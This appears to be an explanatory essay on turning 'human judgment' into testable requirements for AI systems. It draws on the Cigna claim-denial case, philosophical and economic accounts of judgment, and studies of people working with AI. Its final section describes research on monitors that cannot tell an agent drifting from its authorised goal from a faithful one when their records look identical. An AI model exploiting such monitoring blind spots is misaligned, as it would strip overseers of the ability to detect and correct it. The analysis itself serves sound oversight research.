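# Specifying human judgment as a design requirement for AI systems

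## The question and the terms it needs

Human judgment is a person's own assessment of a case that rules and data do not settle, made for reasons the person can give and be held accountable for. Laws, technical standards and professional codes often require it when an AI system helps to decide on a loan, a diagnosis or a job application. They seldom state which decision the person must judge, who that person should be, or how to check afterwards whether they exercised judgment. Specifying human judgment as a design requirement means settling these matters in testable terms before the system is used.

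### A signature without an assessment

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. His health insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350. One of Cigna's medical directors signed the letter, which said the test was not "medically necessary". Internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed show that this doctor rejected roughly 60,000 claims in one month. A program called PXDX compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the procedures Cigna accepted for it. Company doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

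PXDX was list-matching software, not a model trained on data, so it counts as AI only in a loose sense. But many AI systems now operate under the same arrangement, in which a machine proposes a decision and a professional signs it. Cigna disputes the account. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said that PXDX is meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors reject requests without examining them, but it declined to give details. Several former Cigna doctors and Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the list, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and ProPublica later reported that Congress questioned Cigna about the practice in a 2023 letter.

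Suppose Cigna had asked a designer to make sure that its doctors judged these claims. The designer would first have had to specify the decision. PXDX determined whether two codes matched, but the doctor had to decide whether this patient needed this test, which nobody can do without reading the file. The designer would also have had to name a doctor with the power to approve a payment as well as refuse it, put the file on the screen before the signature button worked, and remove the button that signed fifty cases at once.

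At an illustrative five minutes per file, reviewing 300,000 claims would also take 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors doing nothing else for two months. Muney said that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. For small claims, the review can cost more than the treatment. An insurer that finds this too expensive can pay such claims unreviewed, as Cigna had done for some tests, or, where the law allows, tell patients that it refused their claims under a rule. In either case, it would have decided not to require judgment, so a doctor's signature would serve no purpose.

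When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which is what a first test is meant to discover. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the same history and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. A design that forced doctors to open the file would therefore have stopped the first refusal but probably not the second. To catch the second, the designer would have had to require a reason that fits the particular patient and have someone competent read a sample of those reasons.

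### Requirements and principles

In engineering, a requirement states what a system must do, or a condition it must meet, in terms that someone can check against the finished system. For example, "The system displays the patient's file within two seconds in 95 of 100 attempts" is a requirement because a tester can make a hundred attempts and count, whereas "The system must be quick" is too vague to check. Requirements can also apply to the organisation using the software, for instance by limiting how many claims a doctor receives in a day.

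A requirements engineer, systems engineer or business analyst usually writes the requirements for a large project, while in a small firm the product manager may write them. The writer gathers needs from the client, future users, lawyers and experts in the field, works out where those needs conflict, and gets someone with authority over the project to approve the text. Developers build from that text and testers derive their tests from it, so a need it omits will probably be missing from the product too.

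"Keep a human in the loop" is a principle, a general guide to conduct. Principles are useful because the same one can apply to a loan form and to a weapon, and people who would disagree about any detailed rule can often agree on it. But Cigna complied with a literal reading of this one, because a doctor stood between the software and every letter. No tester could have demonstrated a breach, since the principle includes no testable condition.

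A judgment requirement is a checkable statement of which decision a person must judge, who that person is, and what the system and the organisation must provide for it. For the insurer it might run as follows:

> The system sends no denial on medical grounds until a doctor with authority to approve the claim has opened the patient's file and recorded a reason drawn from it. The insurer sets aside time for this, and a second doctor reads a monthly sample of the reasons.

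A careful engineer would split that into four or five separate requirements and replace "allots time" with a number. Even this rough version can be checked. A tester can try to send a batch of unopened claims and see whether the system refuses, and an auditor can ask for last month's sample.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve an AI agent's proposals as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the firm's policy grants it. AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. According to the paper, evidence that approval is real should include how long approvals take (an average of 1.2 seconds would have stood out), how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, whether the screen displayed the consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews.

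Most of these figures are only indirect evidence of careful review, though. Recorded review time can include a lunch break when the file was left open, and a low rejection rate is equally consistent with a careless reviewer and an excellent machine. The same paper describes a more direct test, in which the firm mixes harmless but materially wrong proposals in with the real ones, blocks them before they take effect, and counts how many the reviewers catch. The test is limited because whoever plants an error must know the right answer beforehand, while judgment matters most when no one has the answer ready.

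### Oversight, decision points and the people involved

Human oversight means monitoring an AI system and intervening in it to reduce harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity to mitigate the risks of using a system for a specific task. They say an overseer intervenes when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions indicate a need, so judgment is only one possible ground for intervening. For example, a manager who monitors claims software and suspends it whenever its monthly denial rate passes a fixed threshold is overseeing the system without judging individual claims.

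A decision point is a place in a workflow where a person, a rule or a machine takes one course over another. Cigna's process had several. The software flagged a claim, a doctor signed, and a patient might appeal, though the company expected only 5% to do so. An earlier decision point came when the company drafted the list. In 2014 Cigna officials considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system. Until then, the company had paid every claim for the test without looking at the file. The officials estimated that adding it would lead the company to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. They noted that the change would create "a negative customer experience", and went ahead. At that meeting people weighed reasons for a whole class of claims, but no one weighed them again when a particular patient's claim arrived. A team that looks for human judgment only at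 the final screen will overlook such meetings.

The reviewer is the person who must judge a case or an output of the system. Cigna's medical directors nominally had this role. A reviewer has to slow down when a case calls for it, but the company sent the directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases each had cleared.

The EU AI Act distinguishes between the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. When a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and the employer who runs the program is the deployer. The provider controls what appears on the reviewer's screen, while the deployer controls the reviewer's training, hours and authority, so neither can secure the reviewer's judgment alone. Cigna is an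 American insurer, but if we apply the European terms to it as an illustration, it held both roles and could have changed both the screen and the workload.

### A short history

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was an early advocate of the idea that some decisions belong to people, whatever machines can do. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that held typed conversations, and was troubled that people attributed human qualities to it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment. He argued on moral grounds that people should not hand computers tasks that demand wisdom or compassion. But he gave engineers no method for the far more common case in which a machine does part of the work and a person does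 the rest.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, took up that case in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She observed that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator must do it when the process is behaving most strangely. Her article makes it hard to believe that a person's presence is a safeguard in itself.

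The principles of the late 2010s relied heavily on the presence of a person. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 held that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. In 2019 an expert group of the European Commission placed human agency and oversight first among seven "requirements" for trustworthy AI, though an engineer would call them principles. The same year the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, called for safeguards such as a capacity for human determination. The expert group conceded that human intervention in every decision cycle of a system is often neither possible nor desirable, but this leaves open which decisions a person should step in on.

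### Why someone has to choose the checkpoints in 2026

For an insurance claim, the place for a reviewer is fairly obvious, even if the reviewer does nothing there. An AI agent may search files, write and run code, send messages and revise its own plan, and a person might check its work at hundreds of points. Agents also complete larger pieces of work without anyone checking. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, by the company's own estimate, OpenAI's agents finished without human intervention 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

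Direct measurements of the time between human checks give shorter spans. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, a threshold that had nearly doubled in three months. These figures date from the turn of the year and cover one product. Some agents do work for hours between checks, including multi-agent systems that Anthropic mentions, but such long stretches were far from typical in this data.

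Volume is the more general difficulty. OpenAI calculated that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had done less work than humans. If the researchers had done nothing but watch the agents in real time, they could have followed about a third of the work. OpenAI is not a typical workplace, as its own researchers and their co-authors concede. Still, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's agent Codex ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

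People respond by checking less often and, perhaps, more selectively. Claude Code by default asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but an interruption is weak evidence of judgment. In 17% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, users interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and Claude itself classified the reasons.

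Product designers have already chosen many of the checkpoints. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that users of five of them could not easily intervene between sending a request and receiving the result. Six could start work in response to an event, such as an incoming email, and carry it out with no person involved. Others asked for approval only for some tasks, depending on the risk. These products may have changed since, but a deployer who specifies nothing still accepts whatever checkpoints the provider chose.

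Choosing them well takes several steps, in order. A design team first has to define judgment precisely enough to distinguish it from merely signing off. It then has to justify requiring judgment, because a reviewer takes time, costs money and sometimes makes the result worse. Once it has those reasons, it can locate the decision points where they apply. The team must then elicit what a reviewer should weigh at those points, which means drawing it out of experts and affected people, including knowledge they do not normally put into words. Next, it has to work out what the reviewer needs to do the job, such as time, information and authority. Only then can the team write the requirement and test it. Legislators and standards bodies may later adopt the result for a whole field. In practice, many teams start with a legal clause requiring human oversight and have to work back to the decision that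 somebody should be judging.

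## What human judgment is and how it differs from oversight, discretion and prediction

Philosophers, economists and psychologists use the word "judgment" for different things, so a design team has to know which meaning it intends. A team that takes judgment to be skill with unusual cases will build a detailed review screen, while one that sees it mainly as a source of error may remove the reviewer altogether.

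### Four accounts of judgment

The oldest account discussed here is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC. Aristotle uses the term "practical wisdom" for the ability to work out what to do. It deals with things that could be otherwise, so nobody can prove its conclusions like theorems in geometry. It also requires knowledge of particular cases. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less for a person's health than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Aristotle observes that young people can excel at mathematics but lack practical wisdom, because particulars become familiar only through long experience.

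Aristotle also holds that a person who reaches the right action by false reasoning has not deliberated well. He separates practical wisdom, which a person uses to command action, from what he calls understanding, which a person uses only to judge what somebody else says. A reviewer who may comment on a machine's proposal but cannot change the outcome has understanding at most. A designer who followed Aristotle would give reviewers the details of the case and the power to act on them, and would make sure that they handled enough whole cases to gain and keep experience.

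In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the themes of his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts judgment with "reckoning", the kind of calculation at which computers excel. He defines judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and says it must suit the situation. "Dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded rather than indifferent, since Smith thinks that a person who judges must care how things turn out. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2026) quotes his remark that most computational systems "don't give a damn." Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning where a situation calls for judgment, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect only that from one another.

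Smith wrote in 2019 that no approach to AI had begun to address how to build judgment, and Mitchell considers this still true. It is hard to see what experiment could settle the matter, because the answer depends on whether anything is at stake for the system itself. People often miss Smith's standard too, and he presents it as something human thinking should aspire to. A bored clerk at the end of a shift, for example, may not care about the outcome. Smith's account also lacks a test that designers need, one for telling tasks that require judgment from tasks for which reckoning is enough. Designers can still take from Smith the advice to keep a person who must answer for the outcome, and to avoid scoring that person on speed alone.

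Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give the word a much narrower meaning. They begin with the textbook model of a decision under uncertainty, in which someone chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world θ. A prediction s changes the probabilities of the possible states, and the decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected payoff:

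max over x of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

F(θ | s) is the probability distribution over states given the prediction s, and u(x, θ) is the value of action x if the true state is θ. In the textbook model, u is known. Agrawal and colleagues drop that assumption and use "judgment" to mean the work of finding u, which takes time and effort.

Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment that may be fraudulent. Suppose, with invented figures, that approving a fraud costs the bank $90 and refusing an honest customer costs it $10 in lost goodwill. If p is the probability of fraud, refusing is better when 90p is greater than 10(1 − p), or when p is above 10%. If the bank instead puts the cost of refusing an honest customer at $30, the threshold rises to 25%. If the software estimates a 15% chance of fraud, the bank would refuse the payment at the $10 figure and approve it at the $30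 figure, though the prediction is the same.

On this account, the designer should show the reviewer a probability and leave the valuation to people, because a verdict such as "refuse" already includes a valuation. Agrawal and colleagues assume, without trying to prove it, that only humans can judge in this sense. In a later interview, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), Agrawal says that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs, and no longer presents this as an assumption. But current language models will rank outcomes on request, so the claim needs more argument than it did in 2019. A better reason for leaving the valuation to people may be that the bank and its customers bear the costs.

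In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb divide judgment further into payoff judgment, which is knowing the best action in a given state, and opportunity judgment, which is the ability to see where someone could start or improve a process. A screen that offers only "approve" and "refuse" gives a reviewer no way to use opportunity judgment, for instance to report that the bank is checking the wrong payments.

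*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines judgment as "measurement in which the instrument is a human mind" and focuses on its accuracy. Like any instrument, the mind makes errors. In one of the book's exercises, readers time five laps of ten seconds on a stopwatch without looking at it. If the laps come out at 9.0, 9.2, 9.4, 9.6 and 9.8 seconds, their average is 9.4, so this person has a bias of 0.6 seconds, and the scatter around 9.4 is noise. The average squared error of 0.44 is the sum of the squared bias, 0.36, and the variance, 0.08, which is the usual measure of scatter.

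Noise can occur between people, as when two doctors diagnose identical patients differently, or within one person. In an example from *Noise* cited by Social Science Space, a fingerprint analyst given only the print calls it a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another. An employer can measure noise without knowing the right answers by having several reviewers assess the same files independently and comparing the results. A designer who followed *Noise* would therefore keep assessments independent and try to have similar cases judged alike. Because formulas often predict more accurately than people, that designer would sometimes use a formula instead of a person.

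Kahneman did not want to remove all disagreement. "Noise is the variability where you don't want it," he said, according to The Conversation. The measurement account suits a diagnosis, which is right or wrong, better than it suits a decision about whether to operate on a frail patient. Two careful surgeons may agree on every probability and still weigh the risks differently. If a hospital treated that difference as an error and trained surgeons to eliminate it, it would remove the weighing of risks that Agrawal and colleagues call judgment.

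### Terms that often stand in for judgment

Prediction is filling in missing information, and judgment is deciding what to do with it. Agrawal and colleagues cite an example of what a machine might report about a mass in a patient's liver: a 66.6% chance that it is benign, 33.3% that it is malignant and 0.1% that it is not real. Someone still has to decide whether those odds justify an invasive examination, which depends on how bad a missed cancer or a needless procedure would be for this patient. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologist or a physician later in the patient's care should decide, which a requirement would have to specify.

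Discretion is permission to choose. A library clerk who may waive any fine under $20 has discretion, even if she waives every fine or tosses a coin each time. She exercises judgment only if she considers the borrower's situation. A person may also have less choice in practice than their formal permission allows. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of Canada's federal AI register, points out that a system that recommends the next step can narrow an official's latitude without changing their formal authority, especially when the recommendations align with performance targets. It adds that tools that summarise documents shift discretion from interpretation to verification, so an official who once read a file to decide what mattered in it now checks whether the tool's summary is correct.

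Oversight can also be exercised without judgment. A manager may suspend claims software whenever its denial rate reaches a fixed level, without judging a single claim. Control is the power to change what a system does, and it doesn't require judgment either. A factory worker who hits the emergency stop whenever anyone crosses a yellow line controls the robot arm, but is following a fixed rule about when to stop it. An outside specialist who studies a difficult case and writes an opinion that the hospital is free to ignore exercises judgment without control. "Meaningful human control", a term from the debate on autonomous weapons, requires more than a stop button. Among other things, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons.

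Formal approval gives a decision its official force. A dean can validate a list of final grades by signing it without reading the exam papers, which is acceptable because the examiners have already judged them. By contrast, no one had read the files before the Cigna doctors signed. A team that finds an approval step in a workflow should therefore ask who assessed the case earlier, and should not call the step a "review" if nobody did.

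### Four hard cases

A reviewer who approves everything the machine proposes may still be exercising judgment, since every proposal may have been sound. It depends on whether she would have refused a bad one. If she would have given the same answer whatever the file contained, she has not assessed the case, even if the outcome is right. Aristotle makes the same point about false reasoning that reaches a right conclusion. Her recorded reasons are some evidence that she assessed the case if they mention facts that differ from file to file, but she could copy such facts into a form without weighing them.

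In the next example, two clinicians agree with an AI system about the same scan. One read the scan alone and wrote down her finding before seeing the system's answer. The other saw the answer first. The first clinician clearly made her own assessment. The second may have too, since doctors routinely take account of other people's findings, but her agreement is weaker evidence that she did. In a comparable case, The Conversation explains, Kahneman's fingerprint analyst is biased if he changes his mind about a print after hearing about the ballistics evidence. He may well be right about the suspect, but he is no longer reporting only what the print shows.

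A clinician's agreement with a machine can be much stronger evidence when she has judged the scan independently. Suppose a scan either shows a disease or does not, and the clinician and the machine are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so when they agree, they are right 81 times out of 82, or nearly 99% of the time. If the clinician simply repeats the machine's answer, the shared answer is right only 90% of the time. Real errors are less independent, since a blurred scan is difficult for both. Still, a hospital that wants a second opinion has to record the clinician's finding before showing her the machine's, particularly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence.

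A caseworker who has no latitude in applying a rule may still need judgment. Suppose the rule grants a housing benefit to anyone who lives alone and earns less than $1,500 a month. If an applicant plainly does both, the rule settles the answer, and the caseworker is reckoning in Smith's sense, however careful and kind she is. But Aristotle notes that error in deliberation may concern either the general rule or the particular fact. Someone may not know that all heavy water is bad, or may not know that this water is heavy. If an applicant's adult son sleeps on the sofa four nights a week, the caseworker may have to judge whether the applicant lives alone. She may also see that the rule produces an unfair result. Aristotle reserves the word "judgement" for discerning what is equitable, meaning fair in a case that a general law fits badly. If the caseworker cannot act on what she sees, the designer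 can at least give her a way to refer the case to someone who can.

The last case is a designer who sets a threshold that later settles thousands of decisions. Whoever set the bank's refusal threshold at 10% weighed the trouble that refusals cause honest customers against losses from fraud. Agrawal and colleagues would call this judgment, and they write that automation means it "can be encoded in machine behavior". They speculate that machines will take over common situations, where somebody already knows the best action, and the most obscure ones, where nobody can do better than a default. People would judge the situations in between, provided a machine could identify which one they faced.

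But the designer never considered the traveller whose hotel payment the bank refused last night. She decided for a whole class of cases, like the Cigna officials who extended the list, and much as a legislator does. Aristotle distinguished the wisdom that makes laws from the wisdom that deals with individual acts. If judgment means deciding a particular case, no human judged that payment.

Das and colleagues looked for this kind of change in the Canadian government's descriptions of its own software. They studied all 409 systems in Canada's first federal AI register, which was published in November 2025 and covers 42 departments and agencies. They counted features such as users, developers and stage of development, then coded the descriptions with ADMAPS, a framework that treats public-sector algorithms as a combination of human discretion, bureaucratic process and algorithmic decision-making.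 They also treated omissions from an entry as findings. One author did the initial coding and refined it in discussion with the other three, but they did not calculate agreement between separate coders.

About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and trained staff keep the authority to decide across the register. But many tools that score risks or sort and classify cases turn tacit professional judgments into "rules, features, and thresholds". Das and colleagues give the examples of Travelers Compliance Indicators and Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Fuzzy Search draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. An officer can dismiss a flag, but the flags influence whom she looks at, and a traveller without one may pass unnoticed. The register contains almost nothing on how officers review flags,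 so readers cannot tell whether a flag is advice or makes a check compulsory.

Das and colleagues read register entries but did not watch officers at work or test any system, so they cannot say how officers previously judged travellers or whether the encoded version is worse. Encoding may even make judgment easier to inspect. For example, a Global Affairs Canada tool builds experienced evaluators' knowledge into machine-readable markers and supplies explanations that people can check. Still, the entries suggest that whoever chose the features and thresholds may have settled more cases than any officer.

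### The working definition and what it leaves out

Requirements can still use the opening definition of human judgment as a person's own assessment of a particular case that rules and data do not settle, made for reasons the person can give and answer for. The bank's threshold is an important policy decision, but it falls outside this definition. Someone should record who made the decision and why, but a team should not count it as human judgment of each payment whose outcome it determines.

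The definition also leaves out hunches that an expert cannot explain, which is a real drawback. Aristotle advised people to attend to the undemonstrated sayings of the experienced, "because experience has given them an eye". A nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. Her hunch should be enough to get the patient a second look, but under this definition it becomes a judgment only when she can point to something, even if it is just a change in his colour since the morning.

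A person can meet this definition, assessing a case honestly and giving reasons, and still be wrong, so a team also needs to measure bias and noise. The definition omits Smith's requirement that the reviewer care about the outcome, because no tester can check for it. Having to answer for a decision only partly substitutes for caring. The definition covers only people, by stipulation, and leaves open whether a machine could ever judge.

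## Reasons for requiring human judgment and the objections to them

People usually give two reasons at once for requiring human judgment. One is accuracy, since a person will catch the machine's errors. The other is authority, since a particular person has the right to make the decision and must answer for it. The accuracy reason weakens as systems improve, because they leave fewer errors to catch. The authority reason does not depend on whether the person or the system is right more often. For example, a model that perfectly predicted a judge's sentences would still have no power to sentence anyone.

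### The argument from authority

Written out, the authority reason has four premises:

1. Some decisions turn on ends that people dispute, or on particulars that no rule foresaw.
2. Someone must have authority over such decisions and answer for them.
3. An AI system cannot now hold that authority.
4. A person's authority is empty unless that person forms a view of the case.

Therefore, whoever designs a system for such decisions must design it so that a person judges.

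Critics of the opening premise reply that many decisions are less individual than they look. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that machines suit decisions that officials make in large numbers and have past data on, such as welfare, hiring and bail. He examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy and the affected person's interest in taking part, and finds that none justifies a general right. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". If a tool overlooks a relevant fact, its owner can add it to the data. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) sets out the same view, that nobody has a reason to prefer human errors to machine errors unless the machine errors are harder to fix.

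Huq recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one person looked into it. But better data would have prevented it, so her case gives little support to the premise. Disagreements about goals are harder to resolve with data. A housing office cannot learn from past allocations whether it should favour the family that has waited longest or the one in most danger. Somebody has to choose the ranking that goes into the office's software, and it will eventually be applied to a family whose circumstances nobody anticipated. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in the *Fordham Law Review*, add that heavy reliance on quantifiable data changes the decision itself. For example, an office that records income but not a tenant's fear of a violent neighbour will end up allocating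 flats by income.

The premise about answering for decisions faces a different difficulty, because an organisation can answer for a decision that no individual made. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that travellers could apply for a reduced fare after flying. Li, Liu and colleagues recount in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) that the airline called the chatbot responsible for its own statements, and that a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024. The airline had to answer for the error, although no employee had considered the passenger's question. That seems good enough for a misquoted fare, since money repairs the harm. Someone who loses a home or a job may also want reasons and a chance to persuade someone who can change the outcome, which a company can offer only through people.

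The premise that an AI system cannot hold authority is a claim about present institutions. Rules confer authority, and a legislature could in principle confer it on software, much as the law already lets companies sign contracts. A change in the law could therefore make the premise false, but a more accurate model would not. At present, a court can seize a company's assets and question its directors, whereas a chatbot has no assets to seize and loses nothing if it explains its actions poorly. The authority that software appears to have also usually belongs to someone else. When a bank's program refuses a card payment, for example, it applies a threshold that the bank set.

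The claim that authority is empty unless its holder has formed a view of the case looks the weakest of the four, because ministers and hospital directors answer every day for decisions they never examined. But a subordinate usually did examine them, and the minister can ask that subordinate for reasons. If software replaces the subordinate, nobody in the chain has formed a view. A defender of automation may answer that a person can judge the procedure instead, by testing the software on 10,000 old cases before adopting it. This does exercise authority, and it is probably enough where the goals are settled and the cases are alike. It does not cover a case that the procedure's designers failed to foresee, because they formed no view on it.

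The conclusion therefore holds for a limited class of decisions and leaves open when the person must judge. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI decisions, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions. A benefits office that automates first decisions may still satisfy all four premises if every appeal goes to an official with the time and power to reverse them, and if the people wrongly refused benefits do appeal.

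### Formulas against experts

The argument that human judgment improves accuracy has faced contrary evidence for seventy years. When the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954, about 20 studies had compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. In such comparisons, both predictions use the same kind of information about a person, such as test scores, life history and interviewers' ratings. The expert weighs this information, sometimes with colleagues, while the formula combines it by a fixed calculation. Researchers then check which predictions came true more often.

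By 1996 there were 136 such studies. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reported that the formula was almost always as good as the expert or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average in predicting human health and behaviour. They did substantially better in fewer than half the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis). But even when the two are equally accurate, the formula is the better choice if it costs less and gives the same answer every time.

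Most of these formulas were far simpler than current AI, which makes the result harder to answer for anyone who defends human judgment as more accurate. The result still leaves some work for people. Interviewers' ratings were among the inputs, so a formula may depend on someone's careful assessment of a patient. The studies also compared only predictions. A parole board can learn from them whether people or formulas better estimate the chance that a prisoner will reoffend, but not how high a chance justifies keeping him in prison.

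Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the expert learns that he has just broken his leg. However, a reviewer who is free to overrule the formula may believe she has found such an exception far too often.

### People working with AI

A reviewer of an AI system usually sees the machine's answer and decides whether to accept it. Suppose the system is right in a share a of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its correct answers. Her review raises accuracy only if

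c(1 − a) > s·a

If a reviewer corrects half the errors of a system that is right 80% of the time, she can spoil up to 12.5% of its correct answers before she does net harm. If the system is right 99% of the time, she can spoil only about 0.5%. A software update that makes the system more accurate can therefore turn a helpful reviewer into a harmful one, even if she works as before. Real reviewers both miss errors and spoil correct answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice from AI and others in which they discounted correct advice.

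*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (interval −0.39 to −0.07).

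That average combines gains and losses. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI, by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy for two tasks. People alone sorted 81% of bird photographs correctly, and with the AI they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, and with the AI they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, which fits both results.

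The studies varied widely, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The loss may also come partly from older studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

Newer evidence makes that hopeful reading less likely. In October 2026 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost entirely different studies from those in the earlier analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of the better performer, or 0.20 without 8 outliers among the 54 experiments. The researchers used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked only 30 papers at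 each stage themselves, so some errors may remain. The sample includes only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the newest models.

The two meta-analyses show that a team cannot assume a reviewer adds accuracy and has to test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on its own task. Neither shows that reviewers are useless. Which comparison matters depends on whether a person must have authority over the individual case. If a hospital must have a doctor decide, AI alone is not an option, and the relevant result is that people generally do better with AI than without it. If nobody needs that authority, the hospital should compare the doctor and AI together with whichever does better alone, and may find that the doctor's time is better used elsewhere. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. The researchers warn that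 this pattern does not establish a cause, but it suggests giving the reviewer only the disputed part of a decision instead of having them redo all of it.

### Testing the authority reason

*The Ineliminable Anchor* is the strongest recent statement of the authority reason. Li and colleagues start from a mathematical point about systems that check themselves. If two runs of an AI agent leave identical records, but the agent drifted from its authorised goal in only one, a monitor that reads only the records must judge both runs the same way and so gets one wrong. Adding monitors that read the same records does not help. For example, a made-up reference in a bibliography can look exactly like a real one, and only a search of the literature can tell them apart. Li and colleagues use "anchor" for any point where such outside information or judgment enters the system.

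They also work out how far apart the checks may be. If each unit of work is correct with probability at least p, given that all earlier units were correct, then L units in a row are all correct with probability at least p^L. To keep this above a target τ, a designer can leave at most

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

units between checks, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, that is 13 units. A task of 100 units then needs eight checks. If each check repairs 99% of faulty stretches and never damages a correct one, the chance that any check leaves a fault behind is at most 3.8%. The hotel reviews suggest that people often fail the second condition. If each check also spoils 1% of correct stretches, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. Li and colleagues concede that reviewers sometimes turn correct outputs into wrong ones, and ask designers to measure how well the checks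 work in the actual arrangement.

Nothing so far requires a person, since a program can search the literature. Li and colleagues agree that designers may automate checks once they have validated them. They reserve for people the authority to set and revise the goal, which belongs to a "principal", the person or institution entitled to do so. They sort tasks into five tiers. Proof checking needs almost no human attention while the system runs, and long open-ended tasks need checks at intervals. For research agendas and policy goals, the principal decides, while AI contributes analysis and advice. For medical sign-off and judicial decisions, an accountable person signs where the governing rules require it. That person needs enough evidence, time and power to refuse.

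The argument is sound within its limits, but part of it is true by definition. Li and colleagues consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, and they define the principal as a person or an institution. This almost immediately implies that authority over the goal rests with people. Someone who thinks a machine could one day hold authority will reject the definition.

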